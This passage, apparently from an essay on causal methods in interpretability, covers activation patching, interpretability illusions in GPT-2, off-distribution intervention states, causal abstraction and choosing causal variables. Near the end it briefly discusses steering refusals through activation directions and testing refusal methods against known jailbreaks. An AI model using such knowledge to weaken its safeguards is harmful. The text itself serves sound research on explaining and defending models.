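Concepts often correspond to directions in a component's activations, so researchers also patch along a single direction. Let a and b be the component's activations on two inputs, and let v be a direction of length one. Patching from the first input into the second gives

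b + (a·v − b·v) v.

This patch replaces the activation's value along the direction v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training it until the patch changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues show how such a direction can mislead. Their toy network takes a number x as input, and its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit is not connected to the output, while the second is connected but always zero.

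| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the first and second units together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row works just as well as the one above it, although the number normally reaches the output only through the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs. Because the direction includes the first and second units equally, the patch transfers half of that difference to the second unit, and the output doubles it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

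Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small with the "Mary and John" sentences. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information about the order of the names to the residual stream, and later heads use it to pick a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier research had found it contributed little. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that disappeared. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

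| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on anything later. A direction can pick up differences between sentences from those dimensions and transfer them to a dimension that does have an effect. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in the dimensions with no effect, most of the direction's influence disappeared.

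Wu and colleagues reply that these are real facts about how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also argue that the test rejects correct answers. In the toy network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would also count as an illusion under the test.

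This counterexample depends on the vector's length, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but say, wrongly in this case, that it would make the apparent illusion larger. The toy network is also a poor place to judge the test. Its output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and removing the part of a candidate that the output ignores turns every candidate into that direction. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which looks better than the third unit's 1.8. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem because the MLP has 768 outputs.

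Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about the size of the effect. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a model can lose half its preference for the correct name without changing its answer, for instance when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much influence would together reliably change the answer.

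The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Patching along the MLP direction affects the output, so the intervention is sound. But patching the whole MLP doesn't help change the answer, so the direction is a bad explanation of how GPT-2 normally chooses the name.

### States the network never reaches

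A patch can combine activation values that never occur together. Suppose two activations, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only convex regions where patching can't produce a point outside the region are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

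They also tested three common interventions on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a separate comparison set of natural activations was.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which it isn't. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network output A, as intended. For one of the two kinds of B input, however, that output comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.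 When they extend the network, the same patched state can also produce a third class, C, in contexts where natural inputs never do.

A patch's success rate may not reveal how far it moves activations from their natural values. On an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained some patches only to produce the right answers and others only to stay close to natural activations. Both kinds gave the intended answer in more than 99% of tests, but the average distance from natural activations was 0.032 for the first kind and 0.007 for the second. In a related test, this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how well patches worked on unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues warn that even a small departure from natural activations might activate a hidden path.

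These are the states for which positivity fails in recordings. An intervention can produce them, but the result describes the model in a state that doesn't arise in normal use. That result may be what an engineer needs to know before altering the model, but it can mislead someone who wants to explain the unaltered model.

### Several explanations for the same interventions

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers match each step of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, change both in corresponding ways, and check whether the outputs still agree. A good match doesn't rule out other algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can match the same network. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,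 2026) makes the same point about circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. Patching one circuit successfully doesn't show that it is necessary or unique, because other circuits in the network may be equally sufficient.

Sutter and colleagues go further. They consider maps that convert a layer's activations into new variables and back without losing information, and prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

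- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
- The activations in each layer identify the input exactly.
- In each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of the map's expressive power comes from the second assumption. If activations identify the inputs, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer after the change and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

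Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tried to match an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Using small neural networks as maps, they got perfect matches even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover those models, so the experiment is more worrying than the proof. On a simpler task, however, one of the three algorithms they tried never matched more than about half the time, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

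Linear maps matched well only once a model had learned the task, which makes them look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Allowing only linear maps assumes something about how networks store information, and it doesn't exclude every bad match, since the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 came from a linear method. Testing on new cases seems a better safeguard, because the complicated maps failed when the test sentences used names that did not appear in training.

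Another approach is to choose interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, repeatedly run such an intervention and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They stop when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, these predictions are all correct, even if the remaining candidates differ in structure.

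They applied this to networks that classify images of three coloured digits, in which the colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their answers conflicted with the digits' shapes after 26% of edits to a single digit. On average, 13.6 edits per image were enough to determine what each network was responding to. An overlooked bypass is as much of a problem here as it is for the front-door criterion, because the guarantee can fail without warning if a network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on. Twenty random extra interventions exposed 69% of the guarantees affected in this way.

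### Choosing the variables

All these methods, like Pearl's, start from variables that someone has already chosen. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues in *Finite Factored Sets* that this choice does much of the work when Pearl infers causes from data. Garrabrant's alternative begins with a finite set of possible situations and counts every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. It rests on these definitions:

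- A factorisation is a set of basic variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values describes exactly one situation.
- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
- One variable comes before another if its history is a smaller part of the other's.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor.

The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid where each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells' starting states, so the history of a cell after t steps is a square of (2t + 1)² starting cells. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Filan that the factors in statistical problems are essentially independent sources of randomness.

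The diet model from the first section shows how an analyst could infer an order in time. Let D be the diet, B a high body-mass index, and S a variable for whether D and B have the same value. D and B match for 60% of people on the diet and 60% of everyone else, so S is independent of D. Suppose, much as with faithfulness, that independence implies orthogonality. D and S then have separate histories. Together they determine B, and changing either one alone changes B, so B's history contains both of their histories. The diet therefore comes before body-mass index. Given only D and B, the PC algorithm could not direct the edge between them, and it can't use a third variable that is a fixed function of them. However, the argument works only if the two percentages are exactly equal, and an analyst would have to explain why they should be.

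Garrabrant's framework allows fixed functions, such as those in a neural network, but for activations it discards a distinction that researchers can test. It treats variables as nothing more than the information they contain, so if two variables are copies, it makes no sense in this view to ask which of them a third depends on. Units A and B, which both detected French, were such copies, but the output depended only on A.

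In *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, Reber (2026) argues that no formal method can supply the causal variables. To say that an attention head makes a model truthful, a researcher has to decide what counts as truthfulness and what it would mean to change it. Reber compares this with asking whether obesity causes death, which has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would gain or lose weight. Reber proposes describing each variable in ordinary language, having a language model label texts accordingly, asking people to check a sample of the labels, and publishing the whole procedure.

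Causal representation learning is a more promising way to find the variables in data. Researchers assume that unknown variables generated the data, and look for conditions under which they can recover those variables up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that changed if the differences are varied enough, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers a mixture of the two.

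This approach still requires assumptions about the causal structure before anyone has seen the data, and Reber dismisses it for that reason. Joshi and colleagues agree that human choices enter somewhere. But some of these assumptions are easier to check than a bare definition. For example, a researcher can look at the pairs of texts and see whether sentiment ever changes without topic. And even if the definition of a variable is a matter of choice, predictions about what happens when someone changes that variable can be right or wrong.

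### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend sorting claims by the evidence they need, using a hierarchy that comes from Pearl. With refusal as the example:

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | These activations predict whether the model refuses | Recordings |
| Intervention | Changing these activations makes refusals more common | Experiments on a set of prompts |
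| Counterfactual | This change would have made the model refuse this particular harmful request | A comparison on the same prompt, with everything else held fixed |

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" are interpreted, and many researchers may use them loosely.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without more controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for individual activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed and see what happens. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. There are many ways to make a prompt more polite, so no single rerun shows what the model would have done if the user had been more polite.

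Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, want authors who make causal claims to include a numbered section on the assumptions behind those claims. Authors would also have to test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. None had such a section, although six discussed some of their assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but it adds little to the first because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and other basic information, not the main text where such a section would appear. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions at all.

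The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, and it covers a case that the hierarchy misses. Makelov and colleagues used an intervention to support the claim that a direction in GPT-2's MLP affects the choice of name. Since the claim is about an intervention, this evidence meets the hierarchy's standard. But the patch activated dormant circuits, which violates one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list for activation patching. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section on assumptions could become a formality, but a reader who sees this assumption in print at least knows which experiment to ask for.

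### Judging methods by practical success

According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by performance on measurable tasks, chosen so that success would bring an ultimate goal closer. Practical successes include improving grandmasters' play with concepts extracted from a chess program and making a language model refuse requests by adding a direction to its activations.

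There are good reasons for this view. A probe that detects dangerous requests better than the alternatives is useful even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Practical tests can also expose empty explanations. The maps that matched an algorithm to random networks scored perfectly by the usual standard of causal abstraction, but they were useless once the names changed.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes based on sparse autoencoders can fail on data that differ from their training data. In their view, success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in actual use.

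Researchers often don't need a causal explanation if they can test the intended use directly. For example, they can test a method for making a model refuse harmful requests against every known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), but not against jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. A causal explanation might help predict how well the method will work on new jailbreaks, but only if the explanation's assumptions still hold for them.
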